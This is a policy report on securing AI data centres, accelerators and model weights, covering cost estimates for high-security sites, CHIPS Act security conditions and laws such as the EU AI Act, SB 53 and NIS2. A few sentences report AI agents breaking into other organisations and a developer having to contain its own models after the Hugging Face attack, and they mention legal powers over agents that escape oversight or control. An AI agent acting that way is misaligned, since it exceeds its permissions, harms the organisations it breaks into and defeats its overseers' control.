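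In NIST's draft SP 800-239, from July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson start from existing data centres instead of an ideal one. They compare these data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the guidance does not cover.

They find that responsibilities change most at the point where users connect. An AI data centre receives requests from outside, often fetches data from other systems, and sends back answers. The usual checks on what each user may do often work poorly, because a request to an AI model can be long and ask for almost anything.

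Attacks are harder to spot at the largest sites, where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, because staff have to tell intrusions apart from ordinary faults. Occasional audits also miss a lot when models and data change constantly. Guo and Tomlinson suggest continuous, automatic records of who used which data and models, but operators have to collect them without slowing the computers down.

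Some of their other suggestions are familiar, such as checking every user and device at each access request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network, and having a person approve critical actions. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated while a program uses it. This could reduce distrust among users, model owners and operators, because an owner could run its model on rented machines without letting the operator read the weights.

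According to Guo and Tomlinson's draft, users need their data kept private, model owners need their weights and algorithms protected from sabotage, and operators need protection from malicious code that tenants bring in. The draft does not assign duties among them. Contracts or a law would have to establish, for example, whether the provider or the previous tenant must clear an accelerator's memory before the provider rents it out again.

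The draft also leaves buildings, staff, power and cooling equipment, and the full supply chain to a separate effort. Guo and Tomlinson say established standards for AI data centre security are lacking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites that train leading models as a distinct class of infrastructure because each concentrates so much value in one place.

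### The few cost figures

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* contains the only construction figure for SL5 in these works. Nevo, who was also lead author on RAND's 2024 report, writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" in funding. Nevo wants the US government to lead the construction. Nevo does not say how many sites this would pay for, how large they would be or whether the figure includes the accelerators.

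For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the price of buildings and equipment spread over their working lives. The estimate rises to $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

At ordinary interest rates, the difference between those two figures implies about $30 billion of servers and networking. Adding the building brings the capital cost to roughly $30 billion to $40 billion. Electricity comes to about $600 million a year on Epoch AI's assumptions.

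| Kind of cost | Ordinary one-gigawatt site | Extra cost of reaching SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Roughly $30 billion to $40 billion | No separate figure; Nevo gives "tens of billions" for whole facilities |
| Running cost | About $600 million a year for electricity, plus staff, maintenance and other costs | No figure |
| Lost research speed | None | No figure |

Nevo's figure is therefore about equal to the price of one large data centre without special protection. It could be the total for a single site where security adds little to the cost, or for several smaller sites where it adds a lot. A government needs to know which, because a security subsidy should cover only the extra cost.

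Servers and networking make up most of the capital cost, so even doubling the price of the building would raise the total by well under half. The SL5 Standard gives no prices, but much of the technology it requires in buildings already exists. The extra cost of custom accelerators is harder to estimate, especially if only a few sites buy them.

Extra staff would probably be a small part of the running cost. A hundred highly vetted people at a hypothetical $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. If security procedures left 1% of the computing capacity unused, the owner would lose about $80 million a year, even after saving some electricity. If a finished site waited three months for an inspector's approval, the owner would lose around $2 billion paying for idle equipment. Delays caused by a shortage of inspectors could therefore cost the industry more than the extra staff.

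Besides leaving machines idle, stronger security slows researchers' work. Staff cannot write and test code interactively inside a weight enclave, so a small change that now takes minutes might have to wait for testing and a signature. RAND expected large productivity losses from SL4 upward but gave no percentage. For a developer racing its rivals, a delay of a few months could cost more than the building work, and a subsidy for that work would not make up for the delay.

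The SL5 Task Force's plan would let a developer put off much of this loss by building the shielded rooms and ordering suitable chips now, but imposing the strictest working rules only if its models became dangerous enough. A government could pay for this readiness without slowing research at first, although some of the money would be wasted if the developer never switched the protection on.

Nevo also proposes building small pilot sites before any full-scale construction. These would provide the first real figures for what a secure site costs to build and run. But the pilots would run inference and no large-scale training, so they would reveal little about how much stronger security slows research. A developer could measure that slowdown by having similar teams do the same work under normal and strict security rules.

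### Which measures one firm can buy

Some measures depend only on money and effort, while others depend on a supplier or the government. The table sorts them for a company that owns its data centre. A developer that rents one would also need its cloud provider's agreement for most of the measures in the first row.

| Who can supply the measure | Examples | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | Shielded rooms and racks, double doors, work in pairs, limits on outgoing data, approved software only | Cost and slower work |
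| A supplier that changes its product | Accelerators that block access from the server, encrypt their links and resist tampering | Years of design work, and too few buyers for the strongest features |
| Anybody, but the benefits are shared | Security standards, test facilities, tools for formal verification, research on hidden attacks in data | Free riding |
| The government | Vetting with official records, encryption devices restricted to government users, secret intelligence on attackers | Legal authority and secrecy |

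At the lower security levels, a subsidy for the measures in the first row would fund little that developers would not do anyway. RAND finds that most leading developers might already follow the practices those levels require for protecting algorithmic secrets. Few firms would line a data centre with radio shielding unprompted, so a subsidy for that would be more likely to change what they do.

Chip makers have commercial reasons to supply some of the features in the second row. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing and 57% were testing it. Nvidia's Rubin system also runs inference two and a half times as fast as the Blackwell version it is compared with, so cloud providers will want to buy it regardless of its security features.

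Protection against physical attack is a better candidate for a subsidy, because most customers do not ask for it. Suppose it would cost a chip maker $500 million to develop, and three AI developers would each pay $100 million for it. The chip maker would not go ahead, even if the safer chip would prevent $300 million of harm to others. A subsidy of just over $200 million would change its decision. The government could instead promise to buy a set number of the chips for its own data centres. Either offer has to come early in the design, when nobody can be sure that the feature will work.

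In one case, developers could avoid waiting for a supplier. An attacker who controls a server might be able to steal data by running harmless, approved operations in a harmful order. Accelerator firmware could check the order, but a developer could instead combine many small operations into one program and verify the whole program. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make the software more complicated to build. Combining the operations would still move one measure from the second row of the table to the first, so the sorting can change as engineers find new methods.

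The case for public money is stronger for the shared goods, because companies can free ride on them. Nevo suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, develop verification tools that non-specialists can use, and that CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) maintain facilities for testing attacks on AI hardware. The essay gives no cost estimate for either. A company could sell access to a test facility, so some of these goods might need public money only for part of their startup costs.

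Work on standards is already under way. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop with talks on the SL5 Standard, a RAND standard for SL3, the government's secure-room rules adapted for AI data centres, and a framework from CAISI. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, recommends that government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A trial would show which rules are workable before a law requires every firm to follow them.

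Both Nevo and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* call for the US Commerce Department to map the supply chains behind AI data centres. A single developer could ask its own suppliers where their parts come from, but it would have trouble getting answers from those suppliers' own suppliers. A government can require answers at every step of the chain and use the same map to advise all the firms.

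A cash grant to a firm would not help much with the measures in the last row, because a developer cannot buy official vetting records or a list of its employees' contacts with foreign intelligence officers. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies also lack access to the NSA's strongest approved encryption devices and to the government's trusted chip suppliers unless they work on government contracts. Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with software flaws that are not publicly known, and that they share warnings with staff who have security clearances. The agencies would have to reveal some of their methods to the companies, and their willingness to do so may be harder to obtain than funding.

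## Public money for AI chips and data centres, and its security conditions

The US government has committed far more money to making chips at home than to protecting them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The main security purchase under the same law is Secure Enclave, a protected defence production line worth up to $3 billion.

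Government purchases of security should be counted separately from factory grants that carry security conditions. When a government buys security, the price roughly indicates how much protection it gets. The size of a factory grant shows only what the company would lose by refusing the condition. A $1 billion grant with a security requirement that costs $5 million to meet adds at most $5 million of security spending, and none if the company would have met the requirement anyway.

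| Programme | Amount | Security condition or product | Who checks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS factory grants | $31.7 billion awarded | Applicants assess their own security and describe their plans | Commerce Department | $13.1 billion paid by April 2026, mostly to Intel |
| Secure Enclave | Up to $3 billion | Trusted production of advanced chips for the government | The government, as customer | Prototypes from an earlier programme |
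| CHIPS research grants | $11 billion budget, of which Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion in awards | A written plan to protect the research | A research security team at NIST | About $507 million spent |
| 2026 awards for the compute supply chain | Up to $874 million | $34 million for detecting counterfeit and malicious parts | Commerce, before it makes final awards | Letters of intent |
| AI Action Plan | No budget | Data centre standards, limits on foreign equipment, threat warnings | Several agencies | No data centre standards by June 2026 |

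### What chip makers promise in return for a factory grant

In the first CHIPS funding notice, NIST asked applicants to review its cybersecurity framework and evaluate their own practices. Applicants had to explain how they would reduce each major risk, for example by dividing their networks into segments or training their staff. They also had to describe their defences against insiders and physical intruders.

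The notice went further on suppliers, requiring applicants to map their key suppliers, identify the senior executives accountable for supply chain risk, and show how they would keep out counterfeit or malicious parts. Applicants also had to discuss techniques such as mapping their suppliers' own suppliers and paying an outside firm to monitor the chain continuously. These requirements suit a chain in which risk passes from suppliers to customers, because they make the chip maker examine companies that receive none of the money.

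However, the framework is a voluntary guide without a pass mark, so an applicant could not fail it as a data centre could fail a test of SL3. Applicants also wrote their own evaluations, and self-assessment hid serious gaps in other US regimes. But Commerce reserved the right to ask for more information on national security before making an award, and to hire outside advisers at the applicant's expense.

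Commerce also favoured companies with relevant experience. GAO reports that officials treated participation in the Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme as a sign that a company knew how to manage national security risks. Choosing such companies makes the government's investment safer without improving the companies' own security.

According to GAO, some award agreements encourage companies to develop relationships with the FBI and join its intelligence-sharing programmes. Companies can decline without breaching the agreement. Commerce also works with the Justice Department to monitor companies and projects for national security threats, and this monitoring doesn't depend on companies volunteering.

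Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) shows how a promise becomes part of a contract. It offered up to $7.865 billion for work at sites in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio. Intel's "representations and warranties", the statements it guarantees to be true, cover cyber security, and an annex contains further restrictions called guardrail provisions. The Commerce Department would pay in instalments as Intel reached agreed milestones, and never more than Intel had already spent on eligible costs.

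Milestones give a government leverage because it can withhold the next payment. But GAO describes the milestones in these awards as mainly building facilities, installing equipment and reaching minimum levels of production. It is much easier for officials to confirm that a factory is making chips than to confirm that nobody has tampered with them.

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel, and Commerce removed the milestones that Intel had not yet reached. The amended agreement counted the projects as complete once Intel had spent the full amount of the award on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel has now received the whole $7.865 billion. Its security promises may still apply, but if Intel breaks them, Commerce has no instalment left to withhold and would have to rely on the contract's other remedies or on its influence as a shareholder.

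Commerce has more leverage over the other companies than over Intel. By April 2026, it had paid them about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the money was still unpaid. It can also demand its money back if a company misses the final deadline for completing a project.

The Trump administration has removed some conditions on public funding for chips but has so far kept security conditions. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies), the administration told the Commerce Department to strip "extraneous policy requirements" from CHIPS-funded factory projects. Commerce has dropped childcare requirements from some awards. But its funding notice for makers of materials and equipment, reopened in October 2025, includes cybersecurity and operational security among its criteria.

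A security condition usually costs the government money, even when the company pays to meet it. NIST expected most grants to cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, and applicants had to show that they would not make the investment without the money. Suppose a company will build a $20 billion factory in the United States only if it receives at least $2 billion, and a new security requirement would cost it $300 million. To get the factory, the government would have to offer $2.3 billion or drop the requirement. It would get the extra security at no added cost only if it had already planned to offer at least $2.3 billion.

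### A protected production line for defence

The US military needs advanced chips that nobody has tampered with during manufacture. Intel (2024) announced that it had won up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to expand what the government calls trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips. The government is paying for protection it wants as a customer, so it does not have to persuade Intel to consider harm to outsiders.

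Secure Enclave builds on an earlier programme, RAMP-C, which began in 2021 and helped defence companies and commercial firms design chips for Intel's most advanced process. Intel (2026) reported in July that it had completed RAMP-C after supporting the manufacture and testing of early prototypes for defence companies. The prototypes are evidence that Intel can make the chips, which Secure Enclave requires, but not that the production line could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

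The programme could also help commercial customers if Intel used the same protections on its ordinary production lines. But most of the benefit goes to the government, and a cloud provider that buys its accelerators from a different manufacturer gets none.

Secure Enclave also led to a dispute over who would pay for it. Commerce initially planned to fold Intel's obligations under the programme into the money it had already set aside for the company, according to Fortune (2024). That would have made security a condition of a factory grant instead of something the government bought separately. Officials eventually kept the two separate, but Congress required the $3 billion to come out of the CHIPS budget. Wccftech's *Intel Secures Around $8 Billion In New CHIPS Act Grants* reports that this made Intel's commercial award smaller than first proposed.

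Other companies lost out too. Fortune reported that Commerce scrapped a planned programme for commercial research and had to reject an application from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials for a $4 billion project in Silicon Valley. An attempt to add $3 billion to the CHIPS budget had stalled in Congress. A government that pays for security from a fixed industrial budget should expect opposition from companies that hoped to get that money, even if they don't object to the security itself.

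### Research grants and the 2026 awards

Research grants carry a different kind of security condition, because someone can steal research results without entering a factory. Applicants for CHIPS research money must submit a written plan to protect their work, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The plan covers staff training, conflicts of interest and attempts by foreign governments to recruit researchers. A NIST team reviews security risks separately from scientific merit, and may give a high-risk applicant a chance to reduce the risks before Commerce decides.

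At the application stage, this condition requires an applicant to describe its procedures, but not to show that it has a security programme in operation. A presidential memorandum sets a stricter requirement for organisations that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. They must run a programme that covers cyber security, foreign travel, insider threats and, where appropriate, export controls.

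NIST had not set aside money to help applicants set up these programmes, although it said limited funding might be available to carry out a plan. It also published advice in its *CHIPS Technology Protection Guidebook*, which is for information only. Advice and templates cost the government little and probably help small companies most, since large chip makers already employ people who can write a plan.

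The 2025 funding call added more terms. The law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), lists a ban on selling or transferring intellectual property from the research to foreign adversaries. Companies must also comply with an existing federal ban on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Both terms are fairly easy to write into a contract. The transfer ban deters companies from selling the intellectual property but does not stop hackers from stealing it, so the security plan still matters.

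These conditions have applied to very little money. GAO found that Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research budget and had spent about $507 million. Of that, $347 million went to the agency's own research and $16 million to companies and other organisations with continuing awards.

One of the casualties was the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research body. Under the law, the centre must emphasise four technical areas, including measurement methods for security and supply chain verification. Such methods would help a buyer check whether a chip is what its maker says it is. Commerce now plans to run the centre itself, and its new funding call allows projects in this area. However, GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

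In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies a total of $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The largest sums are up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to put optical links next to AI processors, up to $245 million for Kepler's new kind of AI memory, and up to $140 million for Multibeam's technology for stacking and connecting chips. CEPA, a think tank, welcomed the awards as a shift from counting factories to funding the bottlenecks in AI computing, and listed "secure electronics" among the areas they support.

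Only one of the seven awards funds security directly. OBSIDIA Semiconductors could receive up to $34 million, about 4% of the total, to develop a way of identifying counterfeit and malicious components without damaging them. A cloud provider with such a tool could check a shipment of parts itself instead of relying on the supplier's assurances. But if the tool compares each part with a genuine one, it won't catch a flaw that the chip maker designed into all of them. It also won't help if customers are unwilling to pay for it or too rushed to use it.

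Commerce still has to investigate the companies and approve final awards, and it will take a minority stake in each. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if somebody stole a company's designs, so it has a financial reason to want them protected. But that loss would not include the harm to a cloud provider or a hospital, and owning part of a company may also make the government less willing to publicise the company's security failures.

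It can be hard to tell from official descriptions which awards pay for security. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (September 2026) announced up to $375 million toward research for a "secure, domestic quantum foundry". "Secure" can mean that a foreign government cannot cut off the supply, or that a spy cannot get into the factory. Locating a plant in the United States helps protect the supply, but the plant's network may be as easy to break into as that of a plant in Taiwan.

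### Data centres: more promises than payments

US policy on data centres relies mostly on land, permits and standards rather than grants. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes several measures that affect data centre security but sets no budget for any of them.

| Measure in the Action Plan | Who leads | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST | Sites for military and intelligence use |
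| Federal land for data centres and their power plants | Agencies that own a lot of land | Companies that build there |
| A ban on sensitive equipment and software from foreign adversaries | No agency named | US AI infrastructure |
| Wider use of classified computing | No agency named | Federal agencies and their suppliers |

The first measure comes closest to a requirement for SL5, because the plan says that these data centres must resist the most determined and capable states. The government had still not produced the standards by June 2026, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. NIST held a workshop the following month with talks on SL3, SL5 and secure rooms, which suggests that officials were still gathering material. Contracts and leases cannot refer to the standards until officials finish them.

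Even finished standards would apply first to sites that handle military and intelligence work. They would protect the government's secret data at those sites. But as with RAND's inference-only sites, a thief could still copy a model's weights from wherever the developer trained it.

The plan's condition on foreign equipment calls for American products throughout the main computing systems, and for power and telecommunications infrastructure free of technology from foreign adversaries. This would reduce the chance that a hostile state had planted something in the hardware, but it would not stop an insider from copying model weights, and American firmware can have flaws too. A product's origin is easier to check than its security, however, because an inspector can check it against an invoice.

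Federal land could give the government a strong bargaining position. Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre, but power is scarce. The American Security Project estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and calls power the most significant constraint on construction. A federal site with electricity and quick permits could therefore be worth a great deal to a company whose other projects were stalled.

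The government has attached other conditions to its support. The Global Network Initiative's *Investments in AI Infrastructure* describes a US arrangement in which companies that lease sites from the Defense and Energy Departments get rapid access to clean power and must buy an "appropriate share" of American-made chips. The chip requirement supports domestic factories. A lease could also require security measures such as shielded rooms or limits on outgoing data, provided the company agreed to them before designing the building.

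Governments elsewhere also pay for AI computing. The same overview lists a $1 billion South Korean fund for chip manufacturers, a $4 billion Brazilian fund that includes AI infrastructure, and a Canadian fund to encourage private AI data centres. It also mentions financing under the European Chips Act and publicly funded supercomputers in Japan. These programmes buy capacity, so their budgets don't measure how much security they add. A government can decide how secure to make the computers it runs itself, but when it pays a private company, it has to write its security requirements into the agreement.

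The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs $2 billion for the cyber and physical defence of AI data centres by 2030, on top of current projections, alongside $500 billion for more computing capacity. The defence figure is 0.4% of the computing figure. It is also far too low to budget for full SL5 facilities, which Nevo puts at "tens of billions". The two estimates cover different things, since the American Security Project is mostly concerned with keeping government and infrastructure systems running through power cuts and attacks, rather than with the theft of models.

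### Help for model developers

Developers mostly receive services rather than cash. The Action Plan tells the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI to help leading American developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also calls for a centre where critical infrastructure operators can exchange information about threats to AI, and for federal agencies to tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of.

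The plan includes no cost estimate for this help, but it could save money overall. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million a year studying the same foreign hacking groups. If an intelligence agency could give all ten equally good information for $30 million a year, total spending would fall by $70 million a year. As with other subsidies, though, the developers might spend their savings on computing power instead of security.

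Developers that received the agencies' free advice on distillation attacks could ignore it without losing a grant or a contract. The government could encourage developers to improve their security by reserving its most sensitive intelligence for companies that reach a certain security level. It has good reason to do this anyway, because a developer with weak defences could leak the information.

Companies also need to share information with the government. A 2015 US law protected them from liability when they shared signs of a cyber attack with the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and the American Security Project notes that a temporary extension ran only to September 30, 2026. Without such protection, a developer's lawyers have another reason to advise against sharing, and the government has less information to pass on to everyone else.

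The plan also proposes public research, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on making AI systems easier to understand and control and harder to manipulate. This research is more relevant than work on locks and encryption to the Hugging Face incident, where a developer needed to contain its own models. Other agencies would fund secure, realistic sites where researchers could test AI systems.

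Government contracts can support security more directly. The plan proposes that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud providers for priority access to computing in a national emergency. If the contract price covers the cost of a secure site, the provider doesn't need a separate subsidy. But the provider may still keep its government customers in a secure area and leave everyone else on ordinary servers.

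### How far a condition can reach

A government can attach conditions to its money that it could not impose by law on a company abroad. Foreign companies can apply for CHIPS factory grants if they spend the money in the United States. The German company Bosch, for example, won $225 million for a factory in California. In its first notice, NIST asked applicants to evaluate the cyber security of the whole organisation as well as the project, so officials could ask a foreign applicant about practices at its headquarters. The government still has the most influence over the plant it pays for.

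The conditions can also affect companies that receive no public money. A chip maker that promises to keep tampered parts out of its factory has to set requirements for its suppliers, wherever they are. In research projects, the main recipient is responsible for protecting all the work, including its partners' share. NIST also forbids people on these projects to work remotely from countries such as China or Russia.

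The Action Plan would extend this approach to data centres in allied countries. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of American hardware, models and software. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would then help arrange deals that met US-approved security requirements. To get the chips and financing, a foreign buyer might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

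The buyer might reasonably ask what protection it would get in return for accepting American security conditions. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework sets out what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked data centres abroad. It warns that countries may turn to Chinese suppliers if the risk of attack becomes too high, and American security conditions would then not apply.

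Conditional funding has less influence over companies that can do without it. More than $500 billion has already gone into new AI data centres in the United States, according to the American Security Project, so a leading cloud provider is unlikely to change how it works for a grant of $50 million. A chip maker that dislikes the terms of a CHIPS grant can decline the grant and still claim a separate federal tax credit for its factory, if it qualifies.

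The length of a security commitment matters as well as the size of the grant. Suppose a company receives $200 million once and must spend $30 million a year on vetting staff and monitoring its network. By the end of the seventh year, it will have spent more than it received. Some promises in Intel's contract last for a "period of performance", while others last as long as Intel may have to share profits with the government. When such a period ends, the company can reconsider its spending, even though attackers may be just as interested in the factory. Annual payments would avoid this problem, but the government could cut them in any year's budget.

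Factory grants also miss part of the chip layer. They pay to build, expand and equip factories, so they do not reach companies that design accelerators but outsource manufacturing. The grants' security conditions can protect these companies' designs at the manufacturer, but not the offices where their engineers write the firmware.

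## Legal security duties on chip makers, cloud providers and model developers

Model developers and cloud providers already have legal duties to protect their systems in some places, and chip makers will take on more from December 2027. The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. Where a fine has two figures, the higher one applies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status |
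|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan that covers the security of model weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
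| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California's | A state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data centre companies, among many others | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | National authorities | €10 million or 2% of turnover | In force, but late in some countries |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres above a size threshold | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | Ofcom | £17 million or 4% of turnover, as introduced | Before Parliament |
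| FedRAMP | Cloud providers that sell to US agencies | A set list of controls | Independent assessors and federal officials | Loss of authorisation | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Report exploited flaws, then design products securely | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting since September 2026, design from December 2027 |
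| US Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | Location trackers on some chips | Commerce Department | Not yet law | In the draft defence bill |

None of these rules names the attacker that a firm must be able to stop, as RAND's security levels do.

### Model developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025 get a transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

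The Act does not define "adequate". Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to show they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under the code, each developer sets a security goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must therefore cover criminals and dishonest employees, but it has to cover a foreign intelligence agency only if the developer expects one to attack. The developer makes the initial judgement, though a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it expects no such attack.

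The code's security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the externalities argument, since a thief gains little from such a model. The code also calls for developers to report the theft of model weights to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. If they comply, the Commission could have the first reliable count of known thefts, though it may not publish the count.

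In late August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, who evaluates the models independently, and how they monitor the models' use. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some reports instead give the figure of 30 for the security inquiry.

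The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received information requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests to those two companies concerned the summer's incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test, while the Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market. Virkkunen, however, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

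Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. Those companies may notice problems that a developer would not report. No fines had been reported by early December, and the replies to the requests are not public, so there is still no evidence of how well developers comply.

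Besides imposing fines, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to its spokesman (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That could cost a developer far more than a fine. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). These tests can show what a model can do, but not whether a thief could get into the building where its weights are stored.

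California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The developer chooses the level of protection, so the state can penalize it for failing to follow its framework but not for choosing weak protections. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

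SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that has signed the code and discovers that a spy has copied its model may therefore have to tell the AI Office in Brussels, but not the authorities in its home state.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. If officials had a one-in-ten chance of discovering weak security, a fine of that size would deter the developer from skipping protection that costs less than €60 million. At the same odds, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter it only from skipping protection that costs less than $100,000. Many measures in the SL5 Standard would cost much more than that.

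In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

### Cloud providers and data centres

NIS2, the EU's main law on network security, requires cloud and data centre companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. When deciding what is proportionate, they must consider how likely and how severe an incident could be, including its effects on society and the economy. This should make them take into account some of the harm to outsiders. But a cloud provider may not know what a criminal could do with a customer's model, because NIS2 does not require the developer to tell it.

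Countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. France's National Assembly passed its bill only on November 17, 2026, by 464 votes to 64, and a joint committee of both houses still has to agree on the text. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that companies will have to issue an alert within 24 hours of a major incident, and that inspections will increase gradually over two years. According to Alliancy's *NIS 2 : l’Assemblée adopte enfin la loi qui impose la cybersécurité*, the French cybersecurity agency wants all the organisations covered, more than 18,000, to comply fully by the end of 2028.

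Éric Bothorel, a legislator who helped steer the bill, said an earlier law would probably have made attacks less effective. He gave no figures, and many companies began preparing without waiting for the law. France's delay also matters less for a cloud provider whose main European office is in another country, because NIS2 makes that country responsible for supervising it.

The UK's 2018 network security rules cover cloud services but not data centres as such. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill would also cover foreign operators that provide the service in the UK.

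These thresholds suit a law meant to keep services running, because an outage at a larger site affects more people. They are less suited to preventing theft, because a site too small for the law to cover could still hold a valuable model. A single rack of modern accelerators draws well under 0.2 megawatts and can hold several terabytes, enough for a complete copy of many leading models.

The bill doesn't set detailed standards. The government will use a statutory code of practice to explain what is "appropriate and proportionate", according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A minister told the committee that operators would also have to give the regulator basic details such as names and addresses (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). Microsoft has asked for an exclusion for data centres that a provider runs only to deliver its own cloud service, because the provider could otherwise have two sets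 of duties for the same operations.

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords in June 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). After the Hugging Face attack, the Lords added a clause about AI agents. Miller's *Cyber security* explains that the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply by letter. Miller, who works for a firm that sells AI security, complains that reporting near misses would still be voluntary.

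The clause's reach is disputed. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But the details will come in later regulations, after the government consults the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. MPs were still debating the bill in late November, so there is no compliance data.

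The UK government also plans to ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. It has counted data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). If the ban covers data centres, their operators would have more reason to prevent attacks, since they could no longer pay to get their data back. The ban would not address spying by attackers who don't ask for money.

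Singapore has gone further than the UK by requiring licences. Its parliament passed a law on October 7 that covers data centres that need at least 10 megawatts or earn at least S$100 million a year from local users, about two-thirds of the country's 70. The regulator can fine an operator up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Some legislators asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries and whether owners of older data centres would get help with upgrades.

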